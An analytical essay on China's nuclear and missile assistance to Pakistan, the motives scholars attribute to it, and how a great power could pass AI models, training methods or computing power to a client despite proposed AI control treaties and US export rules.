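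According to a State Department release quoted in Oneindia's *US Impose Sanctions On 3 Chinese Firms For Supplying Components*, one company in the April 2024 case supplied special welding equipment and a linear accelerator, a machine that can X-ray a finished rocket motor for cracks. Another supplied equipment for testing large-diameter motors, according to the same release. In September 2024, Dawn reported, the State Department accused a Beijing automation institute of helping Pakistan buy test equipment for its two newest missiles, the Shaheen-III and the Ababeel, and "potentially for larger systems". Xi'an Longde Technology Development was on both the April and September lists, either because it kept selling after the first penalty or because the second was for earlier sales.

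These goods support missiles far more capable than the M-11. The Shaheen-III has a range of 2,750 kilometres, which Pakistan chose so that the missile could reach Indian islands in the eastern Indian Ocean. The Ababeel is meant to carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Neither seems to be in service yet. American officials worry more about a missile that could reach the United States. In January 2025 they reportedly told outside experts that Pakistan was "several years to a decade" away from one. Kristensen and colleagues found some support for this, because the penalised Chinese companies make light composite materials used in the motor cases of intercontinental missiles, and Pakistan built a large new motor test stand between 2021 and 2023. They want more evidence before concluding that Pakistan intends to build such a missile.

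The most recent action against a Chinese supplier concerned nuclear work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) named Zibo Topred International Trading Company and twelve Pakistani companies for contributing to Pakistan's "unsafeguarded nuclear activities". They are now on the same licensing list as PAEC. The notice does not specify what Zibo Topred sold. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company poses a significant risk to list it, so the listing is weaker evidence than a court judgment. The notice also added seven companies for missile work, all of them Pakistani. CRS listed no later action against a Chinese supplier to Pakistan when it updated its account in May 2026.

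Some of this trade looks like the work of private dealers. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed nine Pakistani businesses as front companies and purchasing agents for a single Pakistani organisation. A Chinese manufacturer that sold to one of them might not have known who the real customer was.

Other sales are harder to blame on brokers. Lincy found from trade data that Wuhan Sanjiang, a subsidiary of one of China's state-owned missile makers, shipped defence goods in 2014 to the National Development Complex, the Pakistani state body that develops the Shaheen missiles. In 2017 the company sent parts that could be used in missile launch vehicles to another organisation connected with the nuclear and missile programmes. China also reportedly supplied the eight-axle truck that carries the Shaheen-III. China's leaders have less excuse for not knowing about sales by a state-owned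 company, though state ownership does not prove that they approved each order.

The Chinese government could also do more to stop private sales. American diplomats raised a number of missile cases with China in 2022, and most remained unresolved, according to a State Department report that CRS quotes. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not made the effort needed to stop such trade and that after twenty years "it becomes a choice".

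In response to the US sanctions of September 2024, Liu Pengyu, the Chinese embassy spokesman in Washington, said that China opposed unilateral sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction" without a basis in international law, Samaa TV reported. His legal objection had some merit, since no treaty bans these exports, but in the quoted remarks he did not deny that the companies had made the sales. Pakistan had objected in April 2024 to the "political use of export controls", according to Dawn. When the United States sanctioned the National Development Complex itself that December, Pakistan's Foreign Office called the decision biased, according to Profit's *US imposes sanctions on National Development Complex, three other entities*.

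### Whether the power reactors free resources for weapons

Lincy argues that China's inspected power reactors help the bomb programme indirectly by letting Pakistan devote more of its uninspected plants to weapons. Others make the same argument about uranium, money and trained staff. The usual reply is that the reactors burn imported fuel under inspection and have supplied no plutonium to the bomb programme.

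Chinese reactor fuel does little to free Pakistan's own uranium for weapons. A modern power reactor typically needs about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year for every 1,000 megawatts, so the six Chinese reactors need around 700 tonnes a year. Koch and Topping put the capacity of Pakistan's main mine at the time at 23 tonnes a year and thought its deposits might be running out. Pakistan could never have fuelled these reactors itself. Without Chinese fuel it would not have had them, and its own uranium would have been just as available for weapons.

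The old Canadian reactor at Karachi is a partial exception. After Canada stopped supplying it, Pakistan made its fuel from natural uranium at a plant that could process 24 tonnes a year. If the Chinese reactors allowed Pakistan to close the Canadian one, they freed at most 24 tonnes of natural uranium a year. That would yield about 110 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for six or seven warheads at 15 to 18 kilograms each. But the reactor dated from the 1970s and would probably have closed soon anyway.

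The argument about money is better in principle, because a government that borrows cheaply for power stations has more left for other things. But Pakistan has to repay the loans, so only the discount on the interest counts. If the $1.6 billion in soft loans for Chashma 3 and 4 carried interest three percentage points below what Pakistan would otherwise have paid, it would save $48 million a year at first. Mian cites a 2011 estimate that Pakistan's nuclear weapons cost about $800 million a year, and the saving would be about 6% of that. This is a significant sum, but Pakistan gives its weapons high priority and would probably have found the money elsewhere.

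Trained staff are the most plausible link between the Chinese-supplied power reactors and Pakistan's weapons programme. PAEC mines uranium, builds and runs the power reactors, and reprocesses fuel for weapons, so its engineers can move between civilian and military work. The first Khushab reactor was running about two years before Chashma 1 produced electricity, which limits what the Chinese reactors can have contributed, though experience from Chashma may have helped with the three later Khushab reactors. But the power reactors also take skilled staff away from the weapons programme.

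There is good evidence that the reactors' fuel is imported and inspected. Lincy's trade data show that a Chinese state company shipped fuel assemblies for Karachi 2 and 3 in 2020, and IAEA safeguards cover all six working reactors. Published estimates are weaker evidence that none of the reactors' plutonium has gone into bombs. Independent analysts assume that Pakistan's military plutonium came from Khushab, so their figures cannot rule out another source. A better argument is that inspectors count the fuel assemblies, so Pakistan would have had to remove whole assemblies without their noticing.

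Pakistan also has little reason to divert plutonium from the six Chinese-supplied power reactors while it has more bomb material than it uses. The risk would rise if it expelled the inspectors. Such reactors typically produce at least 200 kilograms of plutonium a year per 1,000 megawatts, so the six together leave about 700 kilograms in their used fuel every year, more than Pakistan's entire military stock of plutonium. Pakistan would need a large reprocessing plant like the one at Chashma to extract it.

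## Why China helped, and why the help narrowed

China denies having helped Pakistan's weapons programme, so it has never explained why it did. Outsiders have to infer its motives from what it supplied, when, and at what price. They have suggested five, each of which would have led to a different pattern of assistance.

| Suggested motive | Pattern one would expect |
|---|---|
| Tying India down | Help for India's enemies but not for India, for as long as the rivalry lasts |
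| Earning hard currency | Sales at full price to anyone who could pay, starting after China decided in 1979 to sell its surpluses |
| Obtaining centrifuge technology | Help that starts when Pakistan has technology to offer and ends when China has something better |
| Calming South Asia through deterrence | Help until Pakistan has a reliable bomb, and little after that |
| Weak control over state firms | Small, profitable sales without approval from the top |

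### Containing India

The political scientist T.V. Paul attributes China's help to its rivalry with India. He argues that while India is busy with Pakistan, it has less to spend on the navy and long-range missiles that could match China's, and foreign governments keep treating it as Pakistan's rival rather than as China's equal. He notes that the great majority of China's arms exports went to countries bordering India.

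Paul also cites two China scholars whose views differ on what China wanted, and so on when the help would end. Robert Ross thinks China wanted Pakistan to have a credible deterrent because that was the best way to protect its only ally in the region. In that case China could stop helping once Pakistan's bomb was reliable. John Garver thinks China wants India to face a permanent threat on two fronts. That aim has no natural end, because Pakistan would need to grow stronger whenever India did.

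Chinese officials expressed a view close to Ross's in April 1991, when they told American diplomats that Pakistan's programme was defensive and a check on India. They were still denying involvement, so this was at best an indirect explanation of China's help. If China had believed that nuclear deterrence would calm the region, it would also have had some reason to accept India's bomb. Instead, according to Paul, it opposed even informal recognition of India as a nuclear power more stridently than any other major power did.

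The main problem for Paul's argument is that Chinese heavy water reached India through a German dealer in 1984. The Chinese sellers may not have known where the dealer was sending it, but a government bent on containing India would surely have watched such exports more closely. Another problem, which Paul himself mentions, is that Chinese writers on the great powers rarely discuss India as a significant one. They may have been denying India the status it wanted, or they may not have been very worried about it.

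A paper on the website of SIIS, a foreign-policy institute in Shanghai, rejects Paul's whole approach, arguing that foreign scholars misunderstand friendly nuclear cooperation because they look at it with a "discriminatory vision". Friendship reasonably describes the reactor sales, which both governments acknowledge, but it explains less because the friendship itself grew out of the quarrel with India.

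### Money, centrifuges and loose control

The wish to earn hard currency explains China's nuclear exports in general better than its help to Pakistan. China reportedly made its promises to Pakistan in 1974 and 1976, but the order to sell surpluses came only in late 1979. According to the 1983 American estimate quoted by CRS, that order ended China's "abstention from commercial trade" in nuclear materials.

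The reported prices also count against money as China's main motive. A.Q. Khan said the 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium was a loan that became a gift. Enriching it would have cost about $1 million, at an assumed $100 per SWU. A seller who wanted money could have charged far more, because Pakistan had nowhere else to buy it. Pakistan reportedly paid for missiles and ring magnets, but apparently not for the ingredients of the bomb itself.

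Khan said that Pakistan gave China centrifuge technology in return, so the uranium may not really have been free. The exchange began too late to explain the promise of 1974, but it may explain why China's help became so generous in the early 1980s. It may also partly explain why that help later shrank. Khan described 15 years of centrifuge cooperation, which would have ended in about 1991 if counted from his 1976 trip to Beijing. China decided to buy centrifuges from Russia at around that time, and after that Pakistan had little technology that China needed.

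Weak control over exports could plausibly explain the ring magnets, as the National Security Archive suggested in 2004, but not the uranium, because Deng Xiaoping reportedly approved that loan. Paul goes further and argues that in such a centralised system, sensitive exports could not have continued for years without the leadership's knowledge. This is a good argument about the relationship as a whole, but it does not show that leaders knew of any particular sale.

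The archive also speculated that the decision to help may have come from "elements in the Chinese military", which had strong influence in the nuclear establishment. If so, the help was a deliberate choice by a powerful institution rather than a failure of control. The military had its own reasons to want India distracted, but no Chinese record has confirmed that it made the decision.

India therefore best explains why China began helping and why the help included a bomb design and weapon-grade uranium. The centrifuge exchange probably made China more generous. Money and loose control account for some of the later sales.

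### Kroenig's theory

The American political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, looked for conditions shared by the states that, like China, had helped another state towards a bomb. He studied "sensitive nuclear assistance", which he defines as helping to design or build a weapon, supplying a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or helping with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. His definition excludes power reactors and missiles.

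His reasoning starts from the difference between strong and weak states, which he set out in a talk for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, also called *Exporting the Bomb* (2010). He calls a state strong if it could send troops into the country that wants the bomb. Once that country has a bomb, the strong state can no longer safely invade it or credibly threaten to. The strong state's promises to protect other countries may also be worth less, and a regional crisis could draw it in. A weak state, which could never have invaded, avoids these losses and may gain if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

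Kroenig derives three conditions from this. A state is more likely to give sensitive help if:

- it is weak relative to the recipient;
- the two share an enemy;
- it does not depend for its security on a superpower, which would object.

He tested these on data for 1951 to 2000. *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary by IGERT, a graduate training programme that supported him, lists the possible suppliers as nuclear-armed states and others that had mastered part of the fuel cycle, and the possible recipients as all states without the bomb. He found that the strategic conditions mattered most, and he found no support for economic explanations. The summary is less absolute on this last point, saying that states sometimes help for money, but not when it would harm their own security.

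A companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (2009), lists fourteen pairs of supplier and recipient, involving six suppliers and twelve recipients. France was the supplier in five, China and Pakistan in three each, and the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany in one each. With only fourteen cases in half a century, it is hard to separate several motives statistically.

China's help to Pakistan meets two of the conditions well. The two countries shared an enemy in India, and China did not rely on a superpower for protection when it made its promises in the 1970s. It is doubtful that China was relatively weak, since it had a far larger army than Pakistan and a common border with it, though the border crosses some of the highest mountains in the world. It probably mattered more that China had no wish to invade Pakistan, so a Pakistani bomb did little to limit China's freedom of action.

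A shared enemy doesn't explain China's help to its other two recipients, Iran and Algeria, as well. China and Algeria had no obvious common enemy in 1986, and money is a better explanation there. China also supplied different help. Kroenig's list records help with reprocessing for Algeria, and with reprocessing and enrichment for Iran, but only Pakistan received a weapon design from China. China had also refused Egypt's request for help at a time when no treaty prohibited it. China thus seems to have reserved the most dangerous help for the client whose enemy it shared, while selling less to others.

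### The Soviet Union's help to China, and France's to Israel

China had itself received nuclear help from the Soviet Union, which between 1958 and 1960 "loaned" it key parts for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou and for a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig attributes this partly to Soviet fears that the United States would attack China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. In *Parsing the Hype* (2010), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's summary of a panel discussion, he says the aim was to limit America's role in Asia.

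The Soviet Union and China clearly shared an enemy, but it is less clear that the other conditions were met. The Soviet Union had a long border with China and could have invaded it. It was also a superpower, and by Kroenig's reasoning a superpower has cause to worry about new bombs anywhere. Soviet leaders soon had reason to regret helping China, which tested its first bomb in 1964 and was fighting Soviet troops on the border by 1969. Pakistan was safer for China to help because it was too small to become a rival.

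France's help to Israel, from about 1959 to 1965, fits the theory much better. France built a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. France could not realistically have invaded Israel. The two countries shared an enemy in Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt, which was supporting the rebels France was fighting in Algeria. The United States objected, but France was building its own nuclear force and, according to a review of Kroenig's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, was not vulnerable to American pressure.

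Even here, the shared enemy does not explain everything. France kept helping Israel for about three years after its war in Algeria ended in 1962. The shared enemy also cannot explain why France later agreed to help several other countries with reprocessing, including Egypt, according to Kroenig's own list. The French reprocessing contracts of the 1970s, including the one with Pakistan, look more like ordinary exports.

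The Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan or A.Q. Khan's network then helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Carnegie summary reports that Aslam Beg, a former Pakistani army chief, claimed Pakistan wanted to limit American influence by strengthening America's enemies. Pakistan's government denies having authorised Khan's sales. But if Beg was right, Pakistan helped America's enemies for much the same reason that China had helped Pakistan, an enemy of India.

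### Whether help speeds up a bomb

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig estimated that sensitive foreign help raised a country's risk of acquiring the bomb in any given year by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. He allowed for industry, wealth, rivals, allies and other influences. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%. This figure is more relevant to Pakistan, which had decided to build a bomb before China agreed to help.

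Both figures are very uncertain, because only nine countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 2000, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received such help. The 95% ranges calculated from Kroenig's standard errors are wide. Help multiplied the risk by between 2 and 28 for all countries, and by between 1.1, which is almost no effect, and 17 for those with programmes.

Kroenig's finding held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan in turn to check whether one country was driving it. When he matched countries that had received help with similar ones that had not, he found an even larger effect, of more than 1,200%. But matching can correct only for measured differences. If suppliers chose clients that were unusually determined to succeed, some of the apparent effect of the help would be due to that determination.

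Some of his classifications are also open to challenge. He offers Egypt as an example of a country that failed because nobody would give it substantial help, yet he lists it as a recipient of French help from 1980. His statistics count only whether a country received help, so French help to Egypt counts the same as the help that gave Israel a bomb. He also writes that China provided Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s and that Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. Khan's account and the history of the Hanzhong plant suggest that centrifuge knowledge went mostly from Pakistan to China.

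Alexander Montgomery, another American political scientist, doubts that help speeds up a programme at all. His argument rests on tacit knowledge, the skill engineers acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. A country that imports a finished plant may never acquire this skill, and then cannot fix the plant when something goes wrong. He used this argument in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005) to play down the danger from countries that Pakistan had supplied. According to his Wilson Center profile, every later nuclear power took longer than the American wartime project, even though each knew that a bomb was possible.

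In a later chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, Montgomery found that countries which succeeded without help took less time than those that had it. A reviewer objected in Strategic Studies Quarterly that his unaided countries included the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had all gained knowledge from the wartime bomb project through spies or their own scientists. Comparing only countries that succeeded can also mislead. Help may allow a weak programme to succeed late when it would otherwise have failed, which would raise the average time for aided countries even though the help was useful. Kroenig could therefore be right that help makes a bomb more likely while Montgomery is right that aided programmes are slow.

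By Kroenig's dates, China tested a bomb six years after its first Soviet help, and Israel had one eight years after its first French help. Pakistan took sixteen years, from 1974 to 1990, when he thinks it assembled its first weapon. Pakistan received a wider range of help than either, but France pulled out of Pakistan's reprocessing plant, and Pakistan had a weaker industrial base.

Montgomery's argument applies more to some kinds of help than to others. An enrichment plant is useless to people who cannot run it, but weapon-grade uranium needs no further enrichment. Drawings are somewhere in between, which may be why the Chinese reportedly spent years coaching Pakistani scientists.

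Civilian help may even hold a programme back. The political scientist Jacques Hymans studied Yugoslavia, which received generous civilian nuclear aid from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. He argues that such aid gives scientists more power to resist their government's plans and more chances to leave for jobs abroad. Pakistan's most important returning scientist, by contrast, brought home stolen centrifuge designs.

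### From weapons help to inspected reactors

By 1986 China had reportedly supplied Pakistan with a bomb design and weapon-grade uranium. In the mid-1990s it was supplying magnets and a furnace. Evan Medeiros (2002) writes in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* that by the early 2000s China's nuclear exports were few and under safeguards. American pressure, China's concern for its standing, and Pakistan's reduced need for help could account for the change.

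Medeiros, who spent ten months at a Chinese research institute in 2000, emphasises American pressure, arguing that rewards and penalties played a "significant and enduring role". They drew Chinese leaders' attention to the spread of weapons, pushed China into agreements, and at times forced it to keep them. They also helped create a group of Chinese officials, scientists and scholars who specialised in arms control and then worked on carrying out China's promises. But he thinks pressure was not enough by itself, and that it worked best where China already accepted the principle, had the staff and laws to apply it, and put good relations with Washington above other aims.

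Paul puts more weight on China's standing. As other powers began to treat China as one of them, it gained from rules that favoured great powers, such as the NPT, which recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state but could not give India or Japan the same status. Joining required little of China and brought it trade, technology and respect. But Paul does not think China had come to believe in non-proliferation. He thinks nuclear transfers most likely fell because Pakistan already had a working nuclear force, thanks largely to China.

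In a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), Kroenig draws another possible cause from his theory. He suggests that as China's armed forces gain the ability to operate far from home, new nuclear states become more of an obstacle to them. This could explain why China became more cautious in the Middle East, but it explains less about Pakistan, a friendly neighbour. Kroenig also found that NPT members were less likely to supply sensitive nuclear help, though governments that already intend to stop supplying it are probably more willing to join the treaty.

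The difference between China's nuclear and missile exports is not a good test of the three explanations, because all three would lead one to expect it. Medeiros found that the United States had much more success in changing China's nuclear behaviour than its missile behaviour. He would say that China had accepted the nuclear rules more fully. But by then Pakistan also needed missiles more than bomb material, and no treaty banned missile sales.

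Iran provides a better test of American leverage. In 1997 China agreed to give up its nuclear trade there, which Washington had made a condition for access to American reactor technology. Falling demand cannot explain the decision, because Iran had no bomb and was still a willing customer. Nor can the NPT, which allowed the trade. The agreement is the clearest sign that American leverage changed what China exported.

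Judging by the order of events, falling demand probably ended China's largest transfers to Pakistan, and American pressure did most to end the smaller ones. By 1985, seven years before China joined the NPT, Pakistan could enrich its own uranium and had little reason to ask for more. It still wanted equipment in the mid-1990s, and China supplied the magnets and the furnace even though it had joined the NPT. China changed its policy only after those sales became public and brought a threat of sanctions.

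China went ahead with the reactors at Chashma and Karachi despite American objections, though it argued that an old agreement covered them. This suggests that it cared about appearing to follow the rules, but not enough to give up the sales. By then the United States had less to bargain with, since Clinton had opened the way for American reactor sales to China in 1998.

Medeiros warned that Chinese officials saw some of their promises as political bargains that depended on good relations with the United States. He thought, for example, that American missile defences had made China less willing to cooperate. Relations have since become far worse. If only pressure and rewards had held China back, it would have had a reason to resume its old help, but by CRS's account the Chinese state itself has not done so. Either China's own interests now favour restraint, or Pakistan has not asked for anything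 that would test that restraint.

India remains part of the explanation. In 2003 Paul predicted that China might limit its supplies to Pakistan to keep India from allying with the United States, but would work harder to strengthen ties with Pakistan if such an alliance formed against China. India and the United States have since grown much closer, without a formal alliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) discusses China's later reactor sales in the context of that relationship and the American nuclear deal with India. Paul was right that China would move closer to Pakistan, but as far as the public record shows, this time it offered reactors under inspection and conventional arms, not more help with the bomb.

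## How a patron could arm a client with AI despite a control agreement

No general agreement in force bars states from giving advanced AI to their allies, though stricter rules have been proposed. A patron (a great power that arms or protects a weaker state) can give its client a trained model, the chips to run it or the engineers who built it without breaking any AI treaty. In 2024 the United States and China reached an understanding on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but it does not cover what either gives its allies.

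### What the proposals would ban

Researchers have been adapting nuclear treaties to AI for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the NPT. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a much more detailed draft. The institute is an American group that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The draft's fifteen articles would create a coalition led by the United States and China.

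Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, through a very large number of calculations, which the draft counts in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. These limits are low compared with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company published in January 2025.

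The draft also limits hardware, which it counts in H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared building under continuous monitoring. Members could sell each other chips if the coalition's technical staff tracked them, but the staff would normally refuse sales to non-members.

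Scher and colleagues consider the first article of their proposed AI agreement stronger than Article I of the NPT, which forbids nuclear powers from helping others acquire a bomb. A member of the AI coalition would also have to prevent dangerous AI development on its own territory, and at least not obstruct reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that great powers would keep to a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and they say a treaty without verification would be "toothless". Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposes deterrence instead, since each power knows that its rivals can sabotage an AI project they find too threatening. It would use controls on chips and weights against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A client like Pakistan is neither, so the scheme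 would leave a patron free to arm it unless a rival felt threatened enough to sabotage the result.

Neither proposal is mainly about a great power arming an ally, so the conclusions here about what their terms would mean for a patron and its client are inferences, as is the comparison with Pakistan.

### Model weights and the warhead drawings

China could not get its warhead drawings back once Pakistan had them, and A.Q. Khan's network sold a copy to Libya. A model's weights are even easier to copy because they are a computer file. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that companies have already published, and they try only to prevent large-scale retraining.

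The comparison between weapon drawings and AI model weights fails because drawings only explain how to build something. Pakistan still had to enrich uranium, machine the parts and test the explosives. A client that receives weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it takes to train it.

A client would need few chips to run a very large model. The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so a client could run one on unmonitored chips and run a second copy on another 16 chips in another city. The client could also adapt the model to new work. The draft caps further training of older models at 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about ten weeks.

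None of the fifteen articles specifically forbids a member from giving another state the weights of a finished model. The articles regulate training, hardware and research. Members promise not to engage in activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but a patron could reply that copying an existing model is not an advance. That would be a plausible reading of the text, much like the Chinese official's argument in 1992 that the NPT did not require full-scope safeguards.

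Training methods are harder still to control, because an engineer can pass one on in conversation, with no shipment to detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed for a given result 7.2-fold. If a patron shared a secret method with the same effect, a client could do in about 100 days of training what would otherwise take two years on the same chips.

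The draft controls methods more strictly than model weights. Members may not assist prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or several other means. Inspectors would also interview researchers and track where they work. The small number of people involved makes this easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Long visits also leave evidence. Danny Stillman, the American intelligence official, learned about China's training of Pakistani scientists partly from the hospitality they had received in Shanghai.

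### Chips, remote computing and the uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. The comparison holds in some ways, since both are hard to make and can be counted. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and ASML makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them.

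However, a patron has to ship uranium to its client, but the client can use the patron's chips over a network, with only data crossing the border.

A client that stays outside the treaty and owns 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which the draft requires approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it bans training altogether. Two years is long enough to make the chip limit a practical barrier. These times assume, as Scher and colleagues do in effect, that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, half its top speed at low precision.

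The patron could lend the client some of its own chips over a network. One possible size for the loan comes from an American rule of November 2026, which requires licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. An H100 scores 15,824 on that scale, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times the draft treaty's limit. With that many chips, the two-year run would take about two weeks.

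| H100s the client can use | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (the draft treaty's unmonitored limit) | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 758 (the American threshold) | 3.7 hours | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The figures in the bottom rows are optimistic, because very large clusters lose efficiency on such short runs. But the client still owns only 16 chips and borrows the others, so the limit on unmonitored hardware has not restrained it. At the 2025 price, the 758 borrowed chips would be worth about $24 million, a small sum for a great power.

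The draft lets non-members rent chips in member states. Scher and colleagues chose not to forbid this because inspectors would be monitoring the chips, though they add that the coalition could ban it if necessary. The loan therefore gets round the chip limit completely, but gets round the training limit only if the patron can keep inspectors from recognising the training run.

A patron could try to hide the cluster. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A cluster of 758 is in the uncertain range, and it would have to stay hidden for only about two weeks to finish the run. The patron could also use a military data centre. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated checks there. This concession to armed forces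 is reasonable, but it would make inspections weakest where a patron would most likely host such work.

Third, a patron could arm a client without deception. The draft lets monitored chips run existing models, so the patron could lend the client's armed forces thousands of these chips to run them. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They also warned that monitoring would get harder as models became more capable, and models have become far more capable since then.

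Remote access also suits a cautious patron. By Khan's account, China lent Pakistan the uranium, but it would have had to ask for it back. A patron that provides computing power remotely can watch how the client uses it and cut off access at any time, so it may be more willing to provide remote access than to give the client hardware.

### Chipmaking parts and the ring magnets

The draft is strictest about chipmaking equipment. Even a sale between two members would need the consensus of the Executive Council, the coalition's governing body, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip plant can keep producing for many years, well beyond the few years that a chip is useful. A patron on the council could not legally supply such equipment without its rival's consent, whereas no rule that strict applied to the ring magnets.

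The draft's weak point is its definition of the equipment it covers, which names broad types, such as lithography and etching machines, and leaves the full list to a later annex. A state firm that sold a replacement lens or valve for a lithography machine could then argue that the part was not on the list, as China could over the ring magnets. The coalition would also monitor key inputs to chip production, which would help, but the annex would also have to list those inputs.

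Spare parts for chip plants would help most clients less than the magnets helped Pakistan. Kahuta already had centrifuges that the magnets could keep running, but very few countries have a plant that makes advanced AI chips, and a client without one would gain almost nothing from the parts.

Hardware may be more likely to flow from the client to the patron. Pakistan gave China access to American F-104 fighters in the 1960s and, by Khan's account, to European centrifuge technology later. If a client can still buy American chips and its patron cannot, the client could offer the use of a data centre and receive model weights or training in return. This motive is speculative, but American officials already worry about the data-centre half of the exchange. In May 2026 they confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever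 those subsidiaries operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### Data centres and the Chashma reactors

A patron could sign contracts to build data centres for a client before joining a treaty, and then claim that the treaty did not apply to them. China has used that argument for the later reactors at Chashma and Karachi. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no general exemption for old deals, and it would require members to declare every cluster above the limit within 120 days. But it does not address chips that a member had promised to a non-member before joining. It creates only a "presumption of denial", and a patron could argue that an existing contract was a reason to set it aside.

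A reactor can run for decades under a single exemption. The chips in a data centre are out of date within a few years, so an exemption for a data centre would lose most of its value to the patron unless it also covered replacements. A treaty could take advantage of this by exempting only chips already installed.

In another respect, data centres are more dangerous than reactors. Pakistan would need a large reprocessing plant to get bomb material from its power reactors, but the owner of a data centre can switch from running models to training them by changing the software. An owner with 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit in little more than a day. Occasional visits would be useless against this, so the draft requires continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues also suggest connecting the chips with slow cables, because training requires much faster connections than running a finished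 model. The cables would be a physical obstacle to training, as the lack of a large reprocessing plant is to extracting bomb material.

A client might instead join the treaty, let its patron fill its territory with monitored data centres and then leave. The draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters. A government could refuse, and Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the NPT. They mention kill switches inside the chips as one answer but left them out of the draft.

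### What the United States and China have done since 2025

Both great powers have been spreading AI to other countries, mostly openly. The United States has chiefly supplied chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Even counting each GB300 as only one H100, which understates its computing power, each purchase would be more than 2,000 times the draft treaty's unmonitored limit. If the United States joined such a treaty and the Gulf states did not, supplying replacement chips for these data centres would raise the same question as the later Chashma reactors.

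In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened American policy towards China. It stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip there and began to judge each case separately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The remote-access rule of November tightened policy again. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

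The rule is well designed for that purpose. It counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot split one large customer among several sites. It applies when a data centre changes its use after the chips have arrived, and it covers foreign products that contain even small amounts of American technology. But it restrains a rival while leaving the United States free to supply its own allies. It also does not cover a Chinese data centre that runs on Chinese chips, which China could lend to Pakistan without anyone's permission.

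The United States no longer has a special export control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that would have restricted exports of some weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the export category for weights.

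China's largest contribution has been model weights. Chinese companies have published many of their strongest models for anyone to download, including DeepSeek-R1 and more capable models since, so Pakistan does not need to ask the Chinese government for them.

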